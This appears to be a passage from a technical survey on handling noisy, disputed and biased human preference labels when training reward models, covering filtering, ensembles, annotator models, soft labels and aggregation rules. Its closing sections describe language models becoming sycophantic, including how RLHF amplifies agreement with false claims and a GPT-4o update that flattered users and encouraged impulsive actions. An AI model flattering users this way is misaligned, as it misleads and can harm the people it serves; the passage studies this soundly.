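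Suppose that a dataset has 100 pairs. Annotators reversed 15 of them by mistake. Another 10 have correct labels but are hard, perhaps because the better answer fixes a subtle error that the model can't yet recognize. The other 75 are correct and easy. After brief training, the losses might look like this:

| Loss | Reversed | Correct but hard | Correct and easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
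| 0.69 to 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.3 to 0.69 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| Below 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 55 |

Removing every pair above a cutoff has these effects:

| Cutoff | Reversed pairs removed | Correct pairs removed | Wrong labels left | Equivalent number of clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 15 of 100 | 49 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2 | 7 of 90 | 64 |
| 0.69 | 12 | 9 | 3 of 79 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 29 | 1 of 57 | 53 |

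The last column roughly measures how much can be learned from the remaining data. The number of pairs needed to learn a preference grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², so N pairs with a share ε of wrong labels are about as useful as N(1 − 2ε)² clean ones.

The cutoff of 1.5 removes four errors for every correct pair. Lowering it to 0.69 removes four more errors but also seven correct pairs, so it gains little. Lowering it again to 0.3 removes only two more errors and another 20 correct pairs, which makes the dataset less useful even though its labels are cleaner.

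The measure also understates the damage because it counts all pairs equally. The cutoff at 0.69 removes six of the ten hard pairs, and the cutoff at 0.3 removes nine. The hard pairs may be the only ones from which the model could learn the subtle distinction.

Reversing suspect labels keeps more data than removing them, but it helps only where more than half of those labels are wrong. Reversing the ten labels above 1.5 leaves nine wrong labels in 100 pairs, which makes the set worth about 67 clean pairs. Reversing all 21 above 0.69 leaves 12 wrong labels and lowers the set's value to 58 clean pairs.

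In a real dataset, nobody knows how many labels in each band are wrong. A developer can estimate this by having careful annotators check a random sample, say 50 pairs, from each band.

### Letting models select data for one another

A single model tends to reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose it scores the wrong item in a reversed pair 0.5 higher than the right one. The loss is 0.47, so the pair passes a cutoff of 0.69. Training on it might lower the loss to 0.25, which makes the pair even more likely to pass next time. Similar pairs with correct labels, which could have corrected the mistake, now have higher losses and may fail the cutoff.

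*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by training three reward models together. In each batch, every model selects the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss. The second model trains on the first's selection, the third on the second's, and the first on the third's. The models start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so their accidental mistakes tend to differ. If the first model has fitted a reversed pair, the third probably still gives that pair a high loss and leaves it out of the first model's training data.

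Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three simulated robot-arm tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and using a hammer. A program labelled pairs of clips according to the true reward, then reversed each label with a probability of 20%, 30% or 40%. The robot's controller also learned from one to three expert demonstrations, depending on the task. With 40% of labels reversed, the controller succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks.

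The demonstrations account for much of this. On the button task with 40% of labels reversed, the standard method failed completely. Selection by three models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. With the demonstration but no selection, the method didn't fail completely, but it didn't perform strongly either. On the hammer task, models that selected their own data did better than models with no selection, but worse than models that selected data for one another.

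When 40% of the original labels were wrong, about 80% of the labels that TREND trained on were correct. Since TREND keeps 60 of every 100 pairs, it would train on about 48 correct pairs and 12 reversed ones. It would discard about 28 of the 40 reversed pairs and 12 of the 60 correct ones. By the same rough measure as before, all 100 pairs are worth about 4 clean pairs, and the 60 selected ones are worth about 22.

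Huang and colleagues also used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model that can compare images. On the drawer task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, but TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and TREND did poorly too.

Using several models doesn't help with mistakes they all share. If most annotators favour longer answers, all three models will learn this bias, and each will pass the others the pairs that fit it.

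### Repairing labels with an ensemble

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used a group of models to find suspect labels and repair them. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons, changing the order of the pairs each time. They estimated the strength of each preference by averaging the ten models' score differences between the two replies. The average was 9.16 for a pair in which one reply refused to reveal a singer's home address and the other agreed, and 0.003 for a pair in which both replies asked almost the same question about a running programme.

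For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was negative, so the models favoured the rejected reply even after training on the pair. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs. It agreed with 95.6% of the labels on the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% on pairs with a strength near zero, and 16.4% on the 500 weakest.

They tried a different treatment for each problem:

- **Reversing the weakest fifth.** Reward models trained only on these pairs did worse than chance on held-out data, and reversing the labels made them better than chance. The improvement is almost automatic, because reversing every training label reverses the ranking that the model learns. A model that would have scored 40% should now score about 60%.
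- **Softening the strongest tenth.** When a model trained only on these pairs, its training loss quickly approached zero while its validation loss rose. Soft labels slowed this and clearly improved accuracy. Adding a margin to the soft labels also worked well, but a margin alone helped only slightly.
- **Adapting the margin.** The loss required a larger score difference for stronger preferences, and this improved accuracy when applied to all the data. A pair with a negative strength gets a negative margin, which weakens its pull. At a score difference of −2, a margin of −2 reduces the gradient from 0.88 to 0.50. The paper prints the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but this is presumably a mistake.

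The main comparison tested an unmodified model and four modified versions. One version reversed labels, one used the margin, one did both, and one combined the margin with soft labels for pairs with negative strength. None combined all three treatments. On held-out human labels, the unmodified and margin-only models scored highest, though their accuracy fell after about 4,500 training steps. On GPT-4's labels, the versions that reversed or softened labels were more stable and did better overall.

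Wang and colleagues conclude that the first two models had overfitted to noise in the human labels. The repaired labels may instead have moved away from people's preferences and towards GPT-4's. The reward models and GPT-4 could also share a bias, such as favouring longer answers, which would lead both to contradict correct human labels.

When the reward models were used to train language models, GPT-4 clearly preferred the results of all four versions on harmful prompts, but its preference was less clear on ordinary requests. The margin-only version also improved, so the gain didn't require reversing labels.

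Another weakness of the procedure is that the ten models scored the same pairs they had trained on, so an error that all ten had memorized would look like a strong preference. Developers can avoid this by splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with models trained on the other parts.

### Comparing a label with similar replies

Small-loss selection compares a label with the model's prediction for the same item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes SelectiveRM, which also uses the predictions for similar items. SelectiveRM trains on labels for single replies, such as "safe" or "unsafe", rather than pairs.

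Optimal transport is a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match two collections. SelectiveRM matches recorded labels to model predictions, and the cost of matching label i to prediction j is

C(i, j) = ‖x(i) − x(j)‖² + ℓ(r(i), r̂(j))

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a reply, r is its recorded label, r̂ is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the loss between r and r̂. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share, κ, of the data and leaves out the worst matches.

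Suppose an annotator mistakenly labels a safe reply "unsafe", and the model predicts that it and all similar replies are safe. Matching the label to any of those predictions incurs a large penalty because they contradict it, and so does matching it to the prediction for a truly unsafe reply, because the two replies mean different things. The label therefore stays unmatched and doesn't affect training.

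The experiments flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and measured the squared error on untouched test labels. Co-teaching is an older method in which two models select data for each other.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| SelectiveRM, ignoring meaning | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
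| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving labels out, and comparing meanings adds a little more. The strongest competing method did almost as well, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. The numerical representations came from an existing reward model that had already learned a good deal about what people prefer, and selection may work less well with representations from a model that hasn't.

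SelectiveRM works best when κ is close to the share of correct labels. The researchers estimated this share with Cleanlab, a program that flags likely label errors. It flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels in these three datasets, but 39% in HH-RLHF. They treat the 39% as an estimate of noise too, which is doubtful. They counted 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of comparisons, so they seem to have labelled each reply separately as preferred or rejected. A good reply counts as rejected if the other one was better, and a model that sees only one reply can't predict this.

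In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) split up the pairs instead of looking for labelling errors. Their method learns one summary of all the preferred clips of a simulated robot, then rewards behaviour that resembles it. A few mislabelled clips have little effect on the summary. Performance was stable with up to 20% of labels wrong, but at 40% it fell for every method they tested.

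### Errors, hard cases and minority views

A high loss means that a label contradicts what the model has learned. The annotator may have made a mistake, the pair may be hard to judge, or the annotator may hold a view that most others don't share.

Suppose that 60% of annotators sincerely prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A model that fits these proportions has a loss of 0.51 on the majority's labels and 0.92 on the minority's. Any cutoff between these two values removes every minority label. If the developer then retrains the model, every label in the training data will favor short answers.

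A shared bias can also make correct labels look suspect. If most annotators mistake length for quality, the filter removes the few votes for a better, shorter answer and strengthens the bias.

Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models predicted some labels poorly, including those favouring refusals or simpler answers and those from less educated participants. A filter based on loss would probably remove many of these labels, so developers should compare the removed pairs with the whole dataset by topic, answer length and annotator group.

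### Noise that defeats the detectors

Most tests of selection methods reverse labels uniformly at random, which makes the errors easier to find. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also reversed labels according to answer length. When at least 20% of labels were reversed this way, Dr. DPO, which reduces the influence of badly fitting pairs, did worse than plain DPO.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studied such errors more widely. It tested RIME, which discards or reverses labels that differ too much from the reward model's prediction. For a plain choice between two clips, RIME's measure of that difference is the same as the logistic loss. The table shows the average final reward over five runs for three simulated robots when 30% of the labels were wrong.

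| Pairs with reversed labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Clips with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips with close predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and close predicted rewards | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Different joint forces and close predicted rewards | 338 | 403 | 130 |

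Errors on pairs with close predicted rewards were often the most harmful, especially in combination with another pattern. They can do harm because early in training the model may give similar scores to clips that are very different in quality. They are also hard to detect because the loss is almost the same whichever label is given. If the model's score difference is only 0.1, the loss is 0.64 for one label and 0.74 for the other, so no cutoff can reliably separate right labels from wrong ones.

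Errors on clips with similar movements often did less damage. Li and colleagues point out that such clips usually have similar true rewards, so reversing their order adds little error to what the model learns. Errors linked to large differences in joint forces were sometimes easier to handle than random ones, perhaps because they formed a recognizable pattern.

The results varied a lot between runs and robots. For Walker, the standard deviation with random errors was 177, about half the average. Patterned errors gave a lower average reward than random errors in 83% of comparisons with 10% of labels wrong, but in only 46% with 20% wrong. For each robot and error rate, all eight patterns share one random-error baseline, so one unusual baseline can shift many comparisons.

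Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no protection against noise. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than that only for HalfCheetah, though Li and colleagues count all three results as evidence against it. They didn't test TREND, so it is unclear whether selection by several models would handle these errors better.

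### When to pay for a second label

In the example with 100 pairs, 21 pairs have a loss above 0.69, and 12 of them have reversed labels. Suppose a new annotator who makes independent mistakes 15% of the time relabels those 21 pairs, and the developer uses the new labels. About three of the new labels will be wrong, and the three errors that the cutoff missed will remain. The dataset is then worth about 77 clean pairs, compared with 67 if the developer removes the suspect pairs.

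The advantage depends on the new annotator's accuracy. Many suspect pairs are hard, and if she gets 25% of them wrong, the value falls to about 70. Buying 21 new pairs and filtering the enlarged dataset the same way would raise it to about 82. Collecting more data can therefore be better than checking old labels when new pairs are cheap and the errors are random.

Buying a second label for suspect pairs is a better use of money than collecting new pairs when the suspect pairs contain something the rest of the data lacks. For example, if the filter mostly removes refusals, new data won't help much, because the filter will remove the new refusals too. Second labels also make sense when new pairs are expensive to produce, as with recordings of a real robot, or when the dataset is too small to train a reliable detector.

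Test labels need human checks as well. If a developer removes the test pairs that a model gets wrong, the score rises even if the model hasn't improved.

Having the same annotator label a pair again can catch her slips, while having a different annotator label it can show whether others share her judgement. If annotators choose longer answers because they are skimming, the second label should come from someone with more time to read, since another skimmer would probably make the same error.

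## Modelling annotators instead of averaging them

Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair of answers favour A and 40% favour B. Each annotator might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators might always choose A while the rest always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same score difference, 0.41, in both cases.

The best action may depend on why annotators disagree. If everyone wavers between A and B, people probably find the two answers about equally good, and always giving A does little harm. If 40% of people want B every time, always giving A repeatedly fails the same people, and the developer should look for a way to identify them.

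If annotators split 60/40 on a pair, each person may be wavering with those odds, or each may have a fixed taste that differs from other people's. Single anonymous labels can't distinguish these cases, but labels with annotator IDs can if each person judges the pair, or similar pairs, more than once. Labels from two different people match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time in both cases. Two labels from the same person also match 52% of the time if she wavers, but they always match if her taste is fixed.

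### One true answer, several unreliable annotators

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records without knowing the true answers. Their model gives every annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that annotator records each label for each true answer. It assumes that each question has one true answer and, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, that annotators behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent given the true answer.

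Let C₁(k, l) be the probability that annotator 1 records label l when the truth is k, and let π(k) be how common answer k is. The probability that k is the true answer is then proportional to

π(k) × C₁(k, l₁) × C₂(k, l₂) × C₃(k, l₃)

where l₁, l₂ and l₃ are the labels that three annotators gave. The difficulty is that estimating the matrices requires the true answers, and estimating the true answers requires the matrices. Dawid and Skene solve this with expectation–maximization, which alternates between the two.

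For example, three annotators compare the same 100 pairs. The order within each pair is random, so a single accuracy figure can replace each annotator's confusion matrix. All three agree on 60 pairs. Annotator 1 disagrees with the other two on 5 pairs, annotator 2 on 10 and annotator 3 on 25.

The estimation starts by treating the majority vote as the truth, which gives the annotators accuracies of 95%, 90% and 75%. The next step uses these accuracies to reconsider each pair. Where annotator 1 stands alone, the odds that the other two are right are

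(0.90/0.10) × (0.75/0.25) ÷ (0.95/0.05) = 9 × 3 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.42

or a probability of 59%. The round ends by recalculating the accuracies, with each label counted according to the probability that it is right. They become 95.2%, 88.8% and 71.9%. Repeating these steps eventually gives 98%, 86% and 71%.

| Annotator who stands alone | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right, first round | Final probability |
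|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 59% | 21% |
| 2 | 10 | 86% | 96% |
| 3 | 25 | 98% | 99% |

Annotator 1 ends up outweighing the other two together, because she agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

The method needs annotator IDs and items that several people labelled. Two annotators aren't enough, because their agreement rate can't show which of them makes the mistakes. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models used as annotators, so it started the estimation from a set of human labels.

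Bayesian versions add a prior, a starting belief that stops a handful of labels from making someone look perfect or hopeless. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of sounds and images in video, gave its in-house experts a prior worth 50 labels so that the model would treat them as reliable from the start. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on four datasets. Some of these models also estimate each item's difficulty, which the original model ignores, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. Paun and colleagues say that models of annotators have proved better than majority voting at identifying the accepted label.

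Assuming that annotators make errors independently is a strong assumption. In the cast-iron pan example, the two annotators who mistook length for thoroughness would agree with each other and so look reliable. Assuming that there is one true answer can do more damage. If every pair in a dataset were like the 60/40 one, and each annotator's taste were fixed, the model would treat A as always right and rate 40% of annotators as almost always wrong. It would then count their votes for B as evidence for A.

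### Soft labels keep the split

A soft label can be the share of annotators who chose each answer, which doesn't require one true answer. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue that when people legitimately disagree, this share is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of something else. They trained small networks either on the full distribution of labels or on the majority label alone.

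They measured the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the predicted distribution equals the annotators' distribution and grows as the two move apart. If annotators split 60 to 40 and the model predicts 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31.

| Dataset | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
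|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard (photographs, many of them ambiguous) | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to people's judgements on all three datasets, but raised accuracy only on ChaosNLI. The abstract reports that divergence fell by 32% on average, but in the published figures 32% is the reduction for the photographs alone, and the average is about 20%.

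With few annotators, the observed share of votes is unreliable. If 60% of people favour A, the share among five annotators has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 among 100. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested a way to use small numbers of votes in *Same Target, Different Basins*. Before each pass through the data, they drew one of each item's votes at random and trained on it as an ordinary label. If 60% of an item's votes favour A, the average loss is 0.6 times the loss for A plus 0.4 times the loss for B, exactly as with a soft label, but the individual training steps vary more.

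On photographs with five votes each, training on sampled votes gave a loss of 0.560 against the full distribution of human labels, compared with 0.586 for soft labels. This advantage is small and comes from five training runs. With the full distributions available for training, both methods had a loss of about 0.51, while majority labels did much worse at 0.73. The loss from sampling rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when each sampled vote was kept for 50 passes instead of being redrawn often, probably because the network had time to memorize it.

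Results for reward models are less consistent. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels. On the RewardBench benchmark, the model trained on soft labels scored lower than the majority-label model when the data came from MultiPref (71.7% against 75.9%), but higher when it came from HelpSteer3 (79.4% against 77.7%). On a second benchmark, PPE-P, soft labels gave higher scores for both datasets, by 2.2 points for MultiPref and 0.6 for HelpSteer3.

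Training on soft labels also doesn't guarantee that a model can predict which new pairs people will disagree on. Fang and colleagues found that soft labels shrink the gaps between scores. But *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models trained on every annotator's label still produced similar gaps for disputed pairs and pairs on which annotators agreed. Both findings can hold if the gaps shrink about equally on all pairs.

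A soft label keeps everything that went into the votes, including slips. It also drops the annotators' names, so the 60/40 ambiguity remains.

### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also predict how much opinions of a reply vary. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who she is or which instructions she received. Their model gives each reply a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of preferring A is

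Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²] )

This is Thurstone's model with a spread that can differ from reply to reply. It needs only anonymous comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional preference learning on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The replies themselves accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed without labels. The lower figure for the mixed data reflected the missing information about which criterion each annotator had used.

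They then used the spread of predicted scores to avoid risky replies, and tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. A distributional model did so for 13.4% when it judged each reply by a very low point in its predicted range (the 1st percentile). Without this caution, the same model's rate was 32.1%, so the caution produced the improvement. The cautious model was less accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

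Comparisons alone don't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Fang and colleagues point out. They add two labels to each reply, one for whether its quality passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people judge a reply to pass the low one and 50% the high one. In a normal distribution, the low threshold is then one standard deviation below the mean and the high threshold is at the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1.

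Trained on MultiPref, this approach reached between 78.4% and 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for a model with a spread but no thresholds. On PPE-P, two versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% of the plain Bradley–Terry model with soft labels. The competing methods didn't receive the threshold labels, which came from other AI models, so some of the gain may come from those models' existing ability to judge quality. Their labels also can't show how widely people's opinions vary.

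A predicted spread still doesn't show who disagrees. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that such a model treats each item separately, so it can't track one annotator's preferences across items. In the 60/40 case, the model can't learn that the people who want a detailed answer about rust also want one about tax.

### Predictions for a person or a group

To use that information, a reward model needs the annotator as an input. In a simple version, the score difference for annotator j is

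z(j) = z₀ + t(j) × [v(A) − v(B)]

where z₀ is the part that everyone shares, v measures some property of a reply, such as its brevity, and t(j) is how much annotator j cares about it. If z₀ is zero, A is briefer by one unit, and t is 3 for 60% of people and −3 for the rest, the model predicts that members of the larger group choose A 95% of the time and members of the smaller group 5%. A network can learn both the relevant properties and each person's tastes from the data.

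Training these models usually requires annotator IDs or facts about the annotators, such as age or education. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) lists this requirement as a limitation of several existing methods. Some alternatives work without IDs, but they produce a set of possible reward functions without determining which one suits a new user.

In the HH-RLHF experiment, separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness each did better at their own task than one model trained on both kinds of comparison. The helpfulness model predicted 72.6% of held-out helpfulness choices, compared with 68.2% for the combined model. The harmlessness model favoured the harmful reply for 3.7% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for the combined model. But the two sets of comparisons were collected under different instructions, which probably separates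 them more sharply than differences in taste would.

Each annotator usually provides little data. PRISM has about 1,500 participants and 57,900 pairs of answers, or roughly 39 pairs per person. If a participant chooses the longer answer half the time, an estimate of that rate from 39 pairs has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Most preferences are more complicated than a liking for length, and so are harder to estimate.

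When an annotator has given few labels, a model can compensate by pooling, which means starting from her group's average and moving towards her own as her labels accumulate. Suppose a group chooses the longer answer 50% of the time, the model gives that average the weight of ten labels, and a new annotator chooses the longer answer in eight of her first ten pairs. Her estimated rate is (5 + 8)/20 = 65%. Pooling works well if members of a group are alike, but if they aren't, the group averages are misleading in the same way as a single average over all annotators.

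### Is disagreement worth preserving?

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu and colleagues argue that legitimate disagreement should be preserved as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), not only because it helps a model predict or serve people better. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) had made a similar point, that many modern societies see accepting competing values as a value in its own right. On this view, developers should preserve disagreement even where soft labels don't improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues want developers to recruit annotators the way good surveys recruit respondents, with quotas that match the target population, and to publish each person's labels. They accept that this would cost more.

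The most practical argument for aggregation is that a model has to choose one action, since it can't both answer a request and refuse it. Xu and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem and handle it by issuing one binding ruling while recording the dissenting opinions. An AI system could likewise explain other views alongside its answer. This works for a question like whether a language model would need a body to be sentient, which divided annotators in one of their examples. It helps less when people disagree about length, because including both a short and a long version makes the answer long. It also doesn't help with refusals, because harmful instructions are just as usable when the model presents them as a minority view.

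A chatbot, however, can answer different users differently instead of applying one judgement to everyone. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single style of response mainly to the demand for products that are consistent and easy to scale. Sparse data is a more serious obstacle to personalised answers, and pooling only partly overcomes it.

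Some of the variation is also error. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should find out whether a label reflects any preference before they ask how to combine diverse preferences. In the two chatbot datasets that Xu and colleagues cite, pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements, but they concede that nobody can yet reliably separate error from legitimate variation. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticizes earlier work for overlooking that the same labels contain both. The difficulty of separating them is a bigger problem for preserving disagreement as an end in itself than for using soft labels as a training technique. Only legitimate disagreement could be valuable in itself, so developers can't apply that principle without knowing which disagreements are legitimate.

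*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that aggregating labels by majority vote can under-represent some social groups, and describes the choice of voting rule as both a moral and a technical decision.

### Average, majority or worst-off group

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of customers are high-income, and that the chatbot's answer is worth the following to each group:

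| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the grant | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Mentions it in one sentence | 9 | 6 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Explains it in full | 7 | 10 | 7.6 | 7 |

A majority vote leaves the grant out, the highest average selects one sentence, and the rule that protects the worst-off group selects the full explanation.

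Bradley–Terry training would also leave out the grant, because the answer without it wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the others. Training on ratings with a squared-error loss would recover the averages and choose the single sentence, provided everyone used the rating scale the same way.

But Bradley–Terry training doesn't always follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair of answers is equally common in the data, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average share of wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B comes first even though most people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first.

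This rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A with the highest average, 60%.

A method called MaxMin-RLHF aims to protect the worst-off group, but it ignores the size of the groups. If only 1% of the students were low-income, it would still choose the full explanation, while averaging would favour leaving the grant out, which scores 9.9 compared with about 9.0 for one sentence. Like averaging, MaxMin-RLHF also needs values that can be compared between people, which plain comparisons don't provide. *MixDPO* (2026) draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work to argue that no single rule can fully represent conflicting values.

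If the chatbot could ask students whether they might qualify for the grant, it could give each group the answer that group values most. Both groups would then get an answer worth 10, whereas the best single answer is worth 8.4 on average. To learn which answer suits which students, the company would need to record each annotator's income group with her labels.

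## Correcting biases that annotators share

Modelling annotators separately can't correct a bias they all share. Suppose every annotator favours longer answers, so that each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to an answer's score, whatever the words contain. An answer 200 words longer than an equally good one then leads by 1, and under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 73% of comparisons instead of 50%.

Adding annotators makes the estimate of that 73% more precise but doesn't move it towards 50%. The standard error is 4.4 percentage points with 100 votes and 0.44 with 10,000. The bias can also put the worse answer ahead. An answer that should lead by 0.5 but is 200 words shorter ends up 0.5 behind and wins only 38% of the time.

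### Assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident or complex writing hides errors. Five language models wrote 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They wrote some under hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language, and others with no style instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked errors and a different group rated overall quality. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

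| Style | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistent with the request, crowdworkers | Inconsistent with the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

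Crowdworkers reported factual errors three times as often in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, while the researchers found them about half as often in the cautious answers. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so their rates have standard errors of about 5 points, and they were testing their own hypothesis. But even if both styles had the same true error rate, crowdworkers would have missed more errors in the assertive answers. Complexity made little difference to the factual errors crowdworkers reported, but it seemed to make repetition harder to notice. They marked repetition in 3.2% of complex answers, and the researchers marked it in 15.2%.

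Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assured, so this correlation doesn't show that people reward assertiveness for its own sake.

### Length and flattery

In the same data, quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, though again some of the longer answers may have been better. The reward models that memorized pairs in which a simpler answer won had learned a similar association.

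The evidence on flattery, or sycophancy, is mixed. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in HH-RLHF. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) considered whether the user deserved agreement. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, in HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of answers. They then calculated a gap, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

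| Dataset | Equally agreeable | Gap, all pairs | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually right, so much of the overall gap isn't bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the idea that annotators generally like flattery. Chatbot Arena is the exception, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't come only from differences between annotators.

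A weak preference can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimization increases agreement with false claims when agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with high rewards. For example, suppose a model endorses a false claim 30% of the time, and annotators prefer an endorsing reply to a correcting one in 59% of comparisons. The reward gap is then ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36. If the RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength β = 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of endorsing the claim by e^(0.36/0.2) ≈ 6, which raises the rate from 30% to about 72%. The same bias would raise a starting rate of 1% to about 6%.

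### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

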